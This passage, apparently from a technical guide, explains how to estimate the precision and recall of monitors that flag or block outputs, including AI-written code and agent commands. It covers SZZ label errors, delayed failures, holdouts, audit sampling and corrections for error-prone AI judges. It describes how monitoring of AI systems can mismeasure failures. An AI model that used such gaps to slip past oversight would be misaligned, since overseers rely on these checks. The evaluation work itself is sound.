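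1. Find the commits (recorded changes to the code) that fixed a bug, by matching them to reports in the project's bug tracker.
2. For each line that a fix removed or altered, look up which earlier commit last touched that line.
3. Discard any commit that can't be the cause, such as one made after somebody reported the bug.

SZZ names the remaining commits as causes, and a team can count a flag on one of them as confirmed.

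The first step introduces many errors. Lyu and colleagues cite Herbold and colleagues, who found that half of the fixes SZZ identified weren't bug fixes, because developers had filed improvements and other work as bugs. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

The second step goes wrong in several ways. The last commit to touch a line may only have reformatted it. If the fix only added lines, there is nothing to look up. The cause may also be in another file. In one Linux case, a developer changed a constant that several files shared. Each file then needed a unit conversion, but the developer overlooked one. The fix went into that file, which the faulty commit had never touched.

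To measure how often this matters, Lyu and colleagues tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 pairs of fixes and causes that Linux developers had recorded. Precision and recall were both between 40% and 60%. More than 17% of the fixes removed no lines, and more than 13% of the causes shared no file with the fix. Average recall was 13.8% lower than in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021), which used a smaller collection drawn from many projects.

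Errors of this size can badly distort a monitor's measured precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes cause bugs, and a rule flags 50 changes, 30 of them correctly, for a precision of 60%. A version of SZZ with 50% precision and 50% recall would label 100 changes as bug-causing, but only 50 of them would be. If its errors are unrelated to the flags, it would confirm about 15 of the 30 correct flags and about one of the 20 wrong ones, so the rule's measured precision would be about 32%.

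The mistakes often depend on what the rule looks for. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) built 279 small artificial project histories with a known cause for every bug. They ran four SZZ tools in nine configurations, and none solved any of the 17 histories in which the bug came from omitted or deleted code. In 14 of those, the fix only added code, and no tool named any commit. A rule that flags missing permission checks could therefore have a measured precision near zero even if every flag were right, because the fix usually adds the check and SZZ would rarely trace it. A rule that flags wrong comparison signs would have a much higher measured precision, because the fix replaces an existing line.

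Higo and colleagues also found that a tool's total score shows little about what it can do. PyDriller, a popular tool, solved 161 of the histories, and a rule that always blamed the second commit solved 160, but only 97 histories were solved by both. Another tool, SZZ Unleashed, follows each line several commits back by default. Compared with looking only at the most recent commit, this raised recall from 67% to 77% but cut precision from 77% to 52%, because the tool wrongly blamed more commits alongside the real causes.

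Newer methods use language models to look beyond the edited lines. The system in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) first runs ordinary SZZ, then has a model pick the cause from the candidates. If there are no candidates, or the model rejects them all, the system searches the history of every file in the fix, checking at various points whether the bug was already there. *AgentSZZ* (2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of causes are impossible to find by line-tracing, and reports F1 scores up to 27.2% higher than those of earlier methods based on language models. These tools should produce better labels, but if the monitor is also a language model, both may make the same mistake about a piece of code, and the tool will then confirm the monitor's wrong flag.

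### Failures that surface late

A recent flag may be correct even if nothing has gone wrong yet, and confirmation can take years. When Kang and colleagues waited four years instead of two to label FindBugs warnings, the average share labelled actionable rose from 40% to 54%, and the share in Derby, a database project, rose from 10% to 66%. Some of those warnings disappeared for unrelated reasons, but a team that stopped after two years would have called most of Derby's warnings false alarms.

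The easiest way to confirm whether a flagged output failed is to wait for the outcome. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe did this with its fraud detector. A cardholder may take weeks to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge, so a model trained at the end of December used no charges from after October. The drawback is that the evaluation is already two months old when the model goes into use.

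A team that can't wait can correct for the failures still to come:

eventual precision = share of flags confirmed so far / share of failures that surface by this age

Suppose 60% of failures surface within 30 days. If 30% of the flags raised 30 days ago have led to confirmed failures, then 30% / 60% = 50% eventually will. Out of 1,000 such flags, 300 are already confirmed and about 200 more should follow.

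This assumes that new failures surface as quickly as old ones did. If the team has since improved its testing, so that 75% of failures now surface within 30 days, the same 30% implies an eventual precision of 40%. How quickly failures surface also differs between rules. Attackers may exploit a leaked password within hours, whereas a program that slowly runs out of memory may take months to crash. If the team uses one average speed for every rule, it will overestimate the precision of rules whose failures surface quickly and underestimate that of the others.

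The team has to look at older flags to find out how quickly failures surface. It can take every flag at least 180 days old that led to a confirmed failure and calculate what share had done so by day 30, day 60 and so on. These shares form the delay curve. "Eventually" then means within 180 days, and later failures don't count.

Adding newer flags provides more data but can bias the curve. A flag from 40 days ago can't yet have led to a failure that takes 50 days to surface, so if the team pools all the delays, failures will seem to surface faster than they do. Insurers, who face the same problem with late claims, calculate how much the total grows over each interval using only cases old enough to have completed that interval.

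Suppose that among flags at least 60 days old, 120 failures had surfaced by day 30 and 160 by day 60, so the total grew by a factor of 1.33. Among flags at least 180 days old, 80 failures had surfaced by day 60 and 100 by day 180, a factor of 1.25. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.67, so the share of failures that surface within 30 days is 1 / 1.67, or 60%.

With only a handful of failures, the team may have to fit a standard curve instead. The simplest is the exponential, in which a fixed fraction of the remaining failures surfaces each day. An exponential curve that reaches 60% on day 30 reaches 84% on day 60. In the example above, only 80% had surfaced by then, so the exponential would slightly underestimate how many were still to come.

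The same curve also works for a mix of flags of different ages. If 60% of failures surface by day 30 and 80% by day 60, then 100 flags aged 30 days and 100 aged 60 days count as 60 + 80 = 140 flags with complete outcomes. If 70 of the 200 flags have led to confirmed failures, the estimated precision is 70 / 140 = 50%.

The correction is less reliable for more recent flags. Dividing by 0.6 makes the margin of error two-thirds larger. If only 10% of failures had surfaced, dividing by 0.1 would make the margin ten times as large, and a few early failures could double the estimate.

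### Outcomes that nobody sees

Waiting won't show whether a blocked output would have failed. If Stripe blocks a payment, no cardholder will dispute it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and the paper of that name illustrates it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Judges don't release people at random, so the behavior of released defendants shows little about how the jailed ones would have behaved.

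The same selection happens when people can override a monitor. Suppose a monitor blocks 100 outputs and engineers release the ten that look most harmless. If one of the ten fails, precision among the released outputs is 10%, but the other 90 looked more dangerous, and most of them may have been real failures.

A related mistake is to investigate only flagged outputs, which inflates recall. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long studied this as "verification bias", which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, the monitor caught 90 of the 100 failures. If the team investigated only flagged outputs, it would know of only those 90 failures and would calculate a recall of 100%.

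Blocking also damages the training data for the next model. A year after launching its fraud detector, Stripe trained a new one in the same way on the same amount of data, and it performed significantly worse. Manapat says the drop was too large for fraudsters' new tactics to explain. The first model had been blocking fraudulent payments, so the second had far fewer examples of fraud to learn from. According to a talk abstract from PyData, a data-analysis conference, new models trained this way would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier ones had blocked.

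### Shadow mode

A team can avoid the problem at first by running a rule in shadow mode. Every flagged output goes ahead as it would have without the rule, so the team can see which ones fail. If the rule reads only the output, the team can get similar results faster by running it on old outputs whose outcomes are known.

Google's Error Prone team runs each new compiler check over the company's entire codebase before enabling it. The team does this mainly to find and fix existing problems, so that working programs still compile once the check is on, but the run also shows engineers what the check flags.

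However, a shadow run on existing code can underestimate a rule's precision on new code. Google surveyed developers who had encountered a problem while compiling and others who had received a fix for the same problem in existing code. The first group considered 74% of the issues real problems, and the second group 21%. Google attributes the gap to a "survivor effect", in which tests and code review have already removed many of the errors that matter from existing code.

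Shadow mode has other limits. Every failure the rule would have stopped still happens. If another active rule blocks an output, its outcome remains unknown. Once the team turns on blocking, it no longer learns whether flagged outputs would have failed, and the monitored system may begin to change at the same time.

### Random holdouts

After a team turns on blocking, it can keep learning by letting through a small random share of the outputs it would have blocked. This share, called a holdout, is representative of all the flagged outputs because it is chosen at random.

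Manapat illustrates the method with invented figures. A fraud detector scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. It lets a random 5% of those through, and 4,000 of these 5,000 payments turn out to be fraudulent, so precision is about 80%. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so about 80,000 payments above the threshold were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the threshold, where Stripe sees the outcome because it doesn't block them. Recall is about 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%.

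Releasing 5% at every score is wasteful because an output with a very high score is probably a failure, so releasing it does more harm and the team learns less from it. Manapat recommends releasing more outputs near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and very few with the highest scores. The released outputs then no longer represent all flagged outputs equally, so each one needs a weight of 1 divided by its chance of release. For example, an output that had a 1-in-20 chance of release counts as 20 outputs.

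Suppose a monitor blocks AI-written replies to customers that may quote a wrong price. It has flagged 15,000 replies.

| Score | Flagged | Chance of release | Released | Wrong price | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69 | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| 70–89 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 120 | 20 | 2,400 |
| 90–100 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9 | 100 | 900 |
| Total | 15,000 | | 1,210 | 429 | | 6,300 |

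The estimated precision is 6,300 / 15,000, or 42%. Without weights, it would be 429 / 1,210, or 35%, which is too low because most of the released replies had low scores. The team can also use these results to evaluate a policy it has never tried. If it blocked only replies that scored 70 or more, precision would be 3,300 / 5,000, or 66%, but about 3,000 wrong prices would reach customers.

The method requires the team to choose which outputs to release by a truly random draw, and to record each output's chance of release when it makes the draw. Every output must have some chance of release. If the team never released a reply with a score above 90, it would have no evidence about the precision of those flags.

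Very small chances of release also make the estimate unstable. Stripe tracked its precision over a moving 90-day window. A payment with a 1-in-10,000 chance of release has a weight of 10,000, so the estimate jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. In the table, the precision estimate for the highest-scoring flags is based on ten replies.

The team also has to decide what to release as a unit. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, and those attempts aren't independent, so Manapat advises allowing or blocking the whole payment session. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be the whole conversation, because blocked users often rephrase the request and try again.

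### When a holdout would do too much harm

Stripe could measure the cost of a holdout in dollars. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for deliberate fraud losses and spends it where it provides the most information. A wrong price in a customer reply also costs little to correct.

For severe or irreversible harm, no such budget is acceptable. If a monitor blocked 200 commands from coding agents, half of which would have deleted a production database, a 5% holdout would let ten commands run and delete about five databases. If a biology classifier blocks instructions that could help someone make a weapon, releasing even one answer could be unacceptable, and the people at risk never agreed to the experiment. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) notes that high stakes make careful evaluation essential but also harder.

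Sometimes the team can test a flagged output where it can't hurt anyone, for example by running a blocked command on a copy of the database. This works well for commands whose effects stay inside a computer, but it can't show what a person would have done with an answer.

In those cases, the team has to rely on expert judgement. Medicine has a similar problem, because treatment can determine whether anyone learns how well a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions of neurological recovery using ordinary measures for patients whose outcome is certain and experts' estimates for the others.

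A team with a blocking monitor can likewise report two precision figures, one from observed outcomes and one from experts' opinions of blocked outputs. The figures measure slightly different things, because an expert can usually tell whether an answer contains dangerous instructions but can only guess whether the person who asked would have used them.

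## Estimating precision from an audit sample

A team rarely has time to confirm every flag, so it estimates precision by auditing a sample. The sample has to be random. If engineers check only the flags that users complained about, they will find a higher share of wrong flags than is typical and underestimate precision.

### The margin of error

Suppose a team picks 50 flags at random and finds that 45 are correct. The estimated precision is 90%, but another 50 flags would probably give a slightly different figure. If the flags are independent, the number of correct ones follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 50 tosses of a weighted coin. The team can then calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true precision in 95% of samples.

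The simplest method calculates the interval as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated precision and n is the number of audited flags. Here it gives 82% to 98%. It works badly for small samples and for high precision. If all 50 flags had been correct, the interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though 50 audits cannot prove that a rule never errs.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every value of the true precision that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from the candidate value instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are

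(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 79% to 96% for 45 correct flags out of 50, and from about 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to compare interval methods for small evaluations of AI systems. He recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no measure with 15 to 100 items, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. He advises against the popular bootstrap method, which resamples the data many times, because its intervals were too narrow at these sample sizes.

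All of these methods assume that flags are independent. If the 50 flags came from ten conversations with five flags each, and the flags within each conversation were either all correct or all wrong, the team would effectively have ten observations. If the flags were correct in nine of the ten conversations, the interval would run from 60% to 98%.

An interval is useful even when a rule has raised only 50 flags and the team has checked them all. The team knows the precision of those 50 exactly, but it usually wants to know how precise the rule will be on future outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about fully human-labelled test sets.

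### How many flags to audit

If none of n audited flags is wrong, the rule of three says that the true share of wrong flags could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So even if all 30 flags in an audit are correct, about 10% of the monitor's flags could still be wrong. The limit is the error rate e at which an audit would find no errors only 5% of the time. It satisfies (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n when e is small.

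The table gives the number of flags a team has to audit to show, at 95% confidence, that precision is above a target. The calculation uses only the lower confidence limit, because higher precision than expected is not a problem.

| Target | If no audited flag is wrong | If one is wrong | If two are wrong | For an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 | about 80, if true precision is 90% |
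| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | about 180, if true precision is 95% |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | about 2,000, if true precision is 99.5% |

The last column is the most useful for planning. A rule with 95% precision beats the 90% target but has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 audits without an error, so a team that budgets for 29 audits will usually fail to show that such a rule meets the target. The team should also fix the number of audits in advance, because auditing until the result looks favourable makes the confidence level meaningless.

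Showing that precision is above 99% takes so much work that few teams will do it for each rule, and many rules never raise 300 flags.

### Sampling by rule or by score

A simple random sample contains mostly flags from the rules that fire most often. To learn something about every rule, a team can use stratified sampling, which divides the flags into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The flags can be grouped by rule, by range of a classifier's score, or by both.

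Imagine a monitor for AI-written code that has raised 10,000 flags under three rules. The team audits 100 flags from each.

| Rule | All flags | Share of flags | Audited | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked password | 7,000 | 70% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Unsafe database query | 2,000 | 20% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Disabled security check | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 90 | 90% |

Of the 300 audited flags, 220 were correct, which suggests a precision of 73%. This is too high, because the least precise rule raised 70% of the flags but makes up only a third of the audit. The correct estimate weights each rule by its share of all flags:

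precision = 0.7 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.1 × 90% = 60%

To get the margin of error, the team squares each rule's weight, multiplies the square by that rule's p(1 − p)/n, adds the results, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96. The margin is about 7 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a simple random sample of 300 flags. Auditing the rules equally therefore widened the overall margin slightly but gave a usable estimate for each rule. If the team had divided its audits in proportion to the flags (210, 60 and 30), the overall margin would have been 5.3 points, but the estimate for the third rule would have rested on 30 flags.

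Importance sampling goes further by giving each output its own chance of selection, usually based on a score. The team draws outputs one at a time and corrects for the unequal chances with weights, as in the random holdout described earlier. If N is the number of outputs, n the number of draws, and qᵢ the chance that a single draw picks output i, the estimated share of failures is

(1/n) × the sum of zᵢ / (N × qᵢ)

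where zᵢ is 1 if the audited output is a failure and 0 if it isn't. If every output has the same chance, 1/N, this is the ordinary average.

These methods help most when the outcome being counted is rare. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested them on six datasets by estimating a classifier's error rate. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier erred about 1% of the time, they combined stratified and importance sampling and audited 100 images. The mean squared error of their estimate was about a ninth of that from simple random sampling, which would have needed roughly 900 labels to be as accurate.

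The gain depends on how well the scores predict errors. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores led it to the wrong cases. Adding strata fixed this and made the combination 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. But on another digits dataset, importance sampling alone was 3.4 times as efficient as random sampling, and the combination only 2.2 times. Since a team can't know in advance how good its scores are, the combination is a reasonable default.

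### Auditing outputs the monitor didn't flag

To measure recall, the team has to look for missed failures among the unflagged outputs. Suppose the code monitor above left a million outputs unflagged. Its 10,000 flags include about 6,000 real failures. The team audits 200 random unflagged outputs and finds no failures.

If an audit of 200 unflagged outputs finds no failures, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 3/200, or 1.5%, at 95% confidence. In a million unflagged outputs, that would be 15,000 missed failures. If the monitor caught 6,000 failures, its recall could be anywhere from 29% (6,000 / 21,000) to 100%.

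To show that recall is at least 90%, the team would have to show that the monitor missed no more than about 670 failures. That would take about 4,500 audits that find no failures, or 375 hours at five minutes each. Even if true recall were 95%, with about 300 missed failures, the chance of finding none in that many audits would be only about one in four. The work increases as failures get rarer, whereas the number of audits needed to estimate precision depends only on the flags.

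Stratified sampling can reduce this work if the monitor gives scores. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged outputs scored just below the threshold. The team audits 400 of these and finds 20 failures, then audits 600 of the remaining 980,000 and finds none. The estimate is 1,000 missed failures (5% of 20,000), which gives a recall of 86%. A simple random audit of 1,000 outputs would find one failure on average, and often none.

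The estimate is better, but the guarantee is still weak. Six hundred audits with no failures are consistent with a failure rate of 0.5% among the 980,000 low-scoring outputs. That would mean another 4,900 failures, so recall could still be around 50%. If the audit had found one failure in that group, it would have added more than 1,600 failures to the estimate. Scores help locate failures that the monitor came close to flagging, but not those it scored as safe.

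In one published example, stratified sampling improved the estimate of recall much more than the estimate of precision. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) evaluates a model that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with companies. Most paragraphs in the notes are about other topics. Stratified sampling reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 under random sampling to 0.014, and that of the precision estimate from 0.045 to 0.036.

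### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the auditor is always right. In practice, the auditor may be a tired engineer or an AI model, and either will make mistakes. The auditor's sensitivity is the share of correct flags that it confirms, and its specificity is the share of wrong flags that it rejects.

Take an AI judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. It confirms 95% of the correct flags, but also 40% of the wrong ones, so

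share confirmed = 95% × precision + 40% × (1 − precision)

Solving for precision gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

precision = (share confirmed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge confirms 80% of the flags, precision is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. As a check, 1,000 flags at that precision would include about 727 correct ones. The judge would confirm 95% of those (691) and 40% of the 273 wrong ones (109), which makes 800.

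A judge's errors can also make a rule look worse than it is. This judge overstates the precision of every rule whose true precision is below 89% and understates it for every rule above that. At 89%, the number of correct flags it rejects equals the number of wrong flags it confirms, so the errors cancel out.

The formula can produce impossible answers. This judge should confirm at least 40% of any set of flags, even if all of them are wrong. If it happened to confirm only 35% of a small sample, the estimated precision would be −9%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020), a letter about COVID-19 surveys, lists frequent negative estimates as one of the method's two main problems. The other is that users treat sensitivity and specificity as known, although they are estimates from a limited number of cases.

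This second problem can be serious. Suppose the AI judge labels 10,000 flags, and experts check a further random 200 that the judge has also labelled, to find out how often it errs. About 145 of the 200 turn out to be correct and 55 wrong. If the team treated the judge's error rates as exact, its margin of error would be 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes the uncertainty in those rates:

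variance = [c(1 − c)/n + (1 − p)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + p² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here c is the share of n flags that the judge confirms, p the corrected precision, a the sensitivity, b the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of correct and wrong flags that the experts found. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or about 8 points. Almost all of the margin comes from the 200 expert labels, so having the AI judge label a million flags would barely reduce it.

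The team would have done better to ignore the AI judge. The 200 expert labels alone give a precision of about 73% with a margin of 6 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when using a judge helps. If the judge is equally good at recognising correct and wrong flags, their condition implies that it must be right more than about 85% of the time before the corrected estimate can beat the expert labels alone, and about 93% of the time if precision is 90%. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

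### Combining AI labels with expert labels

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, makes better use of the same data. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. It starts with the share of flags that the AI judge confirms and subtracts the judge's average error, measured on the flags that experts have also checked. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it in a form equivalent to

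precision = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the expert-checked set − experts' rate on that set)

For example, the judge confirms 80% of the 10,000 flags. On the 200 that experts also checked, the judge confirms 82% and the experts confirm 74%, so the judge's rate is 8 points too high. The estimated precision is 80% minus 8 points, or 72%. This is below the experts' 74% because the judge's labels suggest that the 200 flags happened to include a slightly higher share of correct ones than the rest.

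A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

precision = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the expert-checked set)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the expert labels, and with λ = 1 it is the ordinary PPI estimate. The team chooses the λ that minimises the estimate's variance. For the judge in the example, this is about 0.67, which gives 74% + 0.67 × (80% − 82%), or about 72.7%. If the judge is useless, λ will be near zero and the judge's labels will have little effect on the estimate.

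Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. Their formulas give the following margins for the example judge, with 10,000 AI labels, 200 expert labels and a true precision of 73%.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.1 points |
| Expert labels alone | 6.2 points |
| PPI | 5.2 points |
| PPI++ | 4.9 points |

The improvement over expert labels alone is modest. Arawjo uses a formula for the number of expert labels that would give the same accuracy without the judge:

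effective labels = expert labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − expert labels / all labels))

ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. It is 0.375 for this judge, so 200 expert labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate about as precise as 316 expert labels alone would. Even an unlimited supply of the judge's labels would raise that figure only to 200 / (1 − 0.375), or 320.

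Based on his simulations, Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and giving up on the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. He recommends at least 30 expert labels on randomly chosen flags. The team must write and adjust the judge's instructions using flags other than these. If it changes the instructions after seeing where the judge and the experts disagree, the judge will agree with the experts more often on those flags than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

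The correction is still needed when the judge and the experts agree closely. Arawjo simulated comparisons between two groups that didn't differ and applied standard statistical tests to the uncorrected AI labels. In one setting with a kappa of 0.81, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect agreement, the tests found a difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This happens because a few errors in the same direction can look like a real difference when there are thousands of labels. A team comparing two rules could therefore conclude that one is more precise when the judge is only more lenient about its flags.

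### When the corrections are unstable

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's J. If J is zero, the judge confirms wrong flags as often as correct ones, and no formula can recover the precision. If J is small, the division magnifies every error. An error of 2 points in the share confirmed becomes an error of 3.6 points in precision when J is 0.55, and 20 points when J is 0.1.

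A judge that reviews flagged outputs is especially likely to have a low J, because the monitor has already wrongly flagged every acceptable output the judge reviews. The judge's specificity measured on ordinary outputs therefore shows little about its specificity on flagged ones.

High precision makes a judge's specificity hard to estimate. If 95 of 100 expert-checked flags are correct, only five wrong ones are left to estimate it from. A judge that rejects three of those five could have a true specificity anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

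Using an AI judge to search for missed failures is harder still. Suppose 0.1% of unflagged outputs are failures, and the judge is assumed to recognise 90% of failures and 99% of acceptable outputs. If it actually recognised 98.9% of acceptable outputs, the estimated failure rate, after correcting for the judge's assumed errors, would be 0.21%, more than double the true rate. Measuring the judge's accuracy on acceptable outputs to within 0.1 percentage points would take around 38,000 expert-checked acceptable outputs, far more than the direct audit it was supposed to replace would need.

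Lee and colleagues point out that a Rogan–Gladen estimate that reuses old expert labels remains valid when precision changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. A PPI estimate that reuses old labels can be wrong even then. If the precision of the flags fell from 73% to 40%, the example judge would confirm 62% of them. Rogan–Gladen would correctly give 40%, but PPI would subtract the old error of about 7 points and give 55%.

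The Rogan–Gladen estimate fails if the judge assesses some flags more accurately than others. Suppose two rules both have a precision of 73%, but the judge rejects 60% of the first rule's wrong flags and only 30% of the second's. If the team measures the judge's error rates on the first rule and applies them to both, it will estimate the second rule's precision at 88%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real data. He had AI judges mark two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions whose correct answers he knew. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate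 expert labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. Fiedler concludes that when the judge is this poor, researchers should make a weaker claim, because switching to another formula won't fix the estimate.

Perfect agreement in a small sample is also misleading. If the judge and the experts agree on all 30 shared flags, PPI calculates the interval as if the judge made no errors, although by the rule of three they could still disagree on up to about 10% of flags. Arawjo suggests adding two invented flags to the expert-checked set, one that the judge wrongly confirmed and one that it wrongly rejected. This widens the interval while keeping the estimated bias at zero.

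When expert labels are scarce, a team can estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping each error rate within a range that the expert labels make plausible. This can add some bias but reduce variance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when it also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The largest gains came with the fewest expert labels.

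### Testing a target and reporting the result

Often a team only needs to know whether precision is above some target. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a target for the true failure rate into a target for the judge's labels, and the same conversion works for precision. If a rule had a precision of exactly 80%, the example judge would confirm 95% × 80% + 40% × 20% = 84% of its flags. The team has to demand more than that to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. With 10,000 AI labels and 200 expert labels, the judge would have to confirm about 87% of the flags before the team could claim with 95% confidence that precision is above 80%. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, about 84.6% would be enough. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test detects good systems less often than PPI does, but a team can use the test to work out how good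 a judge it needs.

Readers can check such a claim only if the team publishes the figures and methods behind it. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval, and stating whether the headline figure is corrected. Arawjo adds the judge's exact model version and instructions, how the team chose outputs for expert labelling, and the effective number of labels. For the example judge, the report would give a corrected precision of 73% with a margin of 5 points, the same margin that about 316 expert labels would give. If the report gave only the raw result, that the judge confirmed 80% of 10,000 flags, readers would infer a margin of less than 1 point around a figure that is 7 points too high.

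## Comparing many rules and setting score thresholds

If a team audits many rules and keeps the ones with the best results, some of them will do worse later, because the best results are partly luck. The same happens when a team tries many thresholds for a classifier's score and keeps the one that did best.

### Rules that look good by luck

Suppose a monitor has 100 rules, each with a true precision of 70%. The team audits ten flags from each rule and enables every rule with at least nine correct. Each rule has a 15% chance of qualifying, so the team will enable about 15. Those rules will average 92% precision in the audit but only 70% once enabled.

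Usually some rules really are more precise than others. If 20 of the 100 rules had a precision of 95% and the other 80 had 70%, about 18 of the better rules and 12 of the worse ones would qualify, so two in five of the enabled rules would be worse ones. The base-rate problem therefore applies to rules as well as outputs.

The simplest remedy is a fresh sample. The team uses the first audit only to choose rules, then audits new flags from the chosen rules and reports only the second result. It has to leave out the original ten flags per rule because it chose the rules for doing well on them. If the team audited 50 new flags from each of the 15 lucky rules, each rule would average 35 correct and have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting 45 or more. This would mean auditing 750 more flags.

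Another remedy is to require stronger evidence for each rule. A single rule needs 14 correct flags out of 14 to show, at 95% confidence, that its precision is above 80%. But if 100 rules all had a precision of exactly 80%, about four would pass that test by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of rules, so each of the 100 rules is tested at 0.05% and needs 35 correct flags out of 35. The chance of wrongly passing one or more rules is then at most 5%.

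The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of passed rules that should not have passed. Each rule gets a p-value, the chance that a rule with a precision of exactly 80% would do at least as well in the audit. If the team accepts an expected share of 10%, the procedure finds the largest number k for which at least k of the 100 rules have a p-value of at most 10% × k/100, and passes those rules. If k is 20, each of the 20 rules needs a p-value of at most 2%, which takes a result such as 18 correct flags out of 18.

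### Pulling small samples towards the average

Shrinkage corrects the estimates themselves. It pulls each rule's result towards the average of all the rules, and pulls hardest on the rules with the fewest audits. The usual method describes what the team expects of a typical rule with a beta distribution, called the prior. A Beta(7, 3) prior acts like ten earlier flags, seven of them correct. For a prior Beta(a, b),

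estimated precision = (a + correct flags) / (a + b + audited flags)

| Audit result | Raw precision | Estimate with a Beta(7, 3) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 correct | 100% | 12/15 = 80% |
| 9 of 10 correct | 90% | 16/20 = 80% |
| 45 of 50 correct | 90% | 52/60 = 87% |
| 1 of 5 correct | 20% | 8/15 = 53% |

The rule with five correct flags out of five now ranks below the one with 45 out of 50. The method also gives a distribution for each rule's precision. For the rule with five out of five, this distribution is Beta(12, 3). There is a 95% probability that the rule's precision is between 57% and 95%, and a 55% probability that it is above 80%.

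The team can estimate the prior from the audits of all its rules. If every rule had a precision of 70%, the results of ten-flag audits would have a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points from luck alone. If the actual results have a standard deviation of 19.5 points, the rules must differ in precision, and a Beta(7, 3) prior matches that spread. If the standard deviation were only 14.5 points, the best estimate for every rule would be 70%, even for a rule whose ten audited flags were all correct.

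If the prior is right, the estimates stay accurate on average even when the team picks the best-looking rules. Rules picked for being right in nine out of ten checked cases will average 80% precision, as estimated. A wrong prior makes the estimates wrong, so the prior should come from similar rules on similar outputs. *Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking* (Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2004) reports that an automatic checker for use of freed memory was right 14 times out of 20 on Linux (70%), but 17 times out of 44 on a commercial program called System X (39%).

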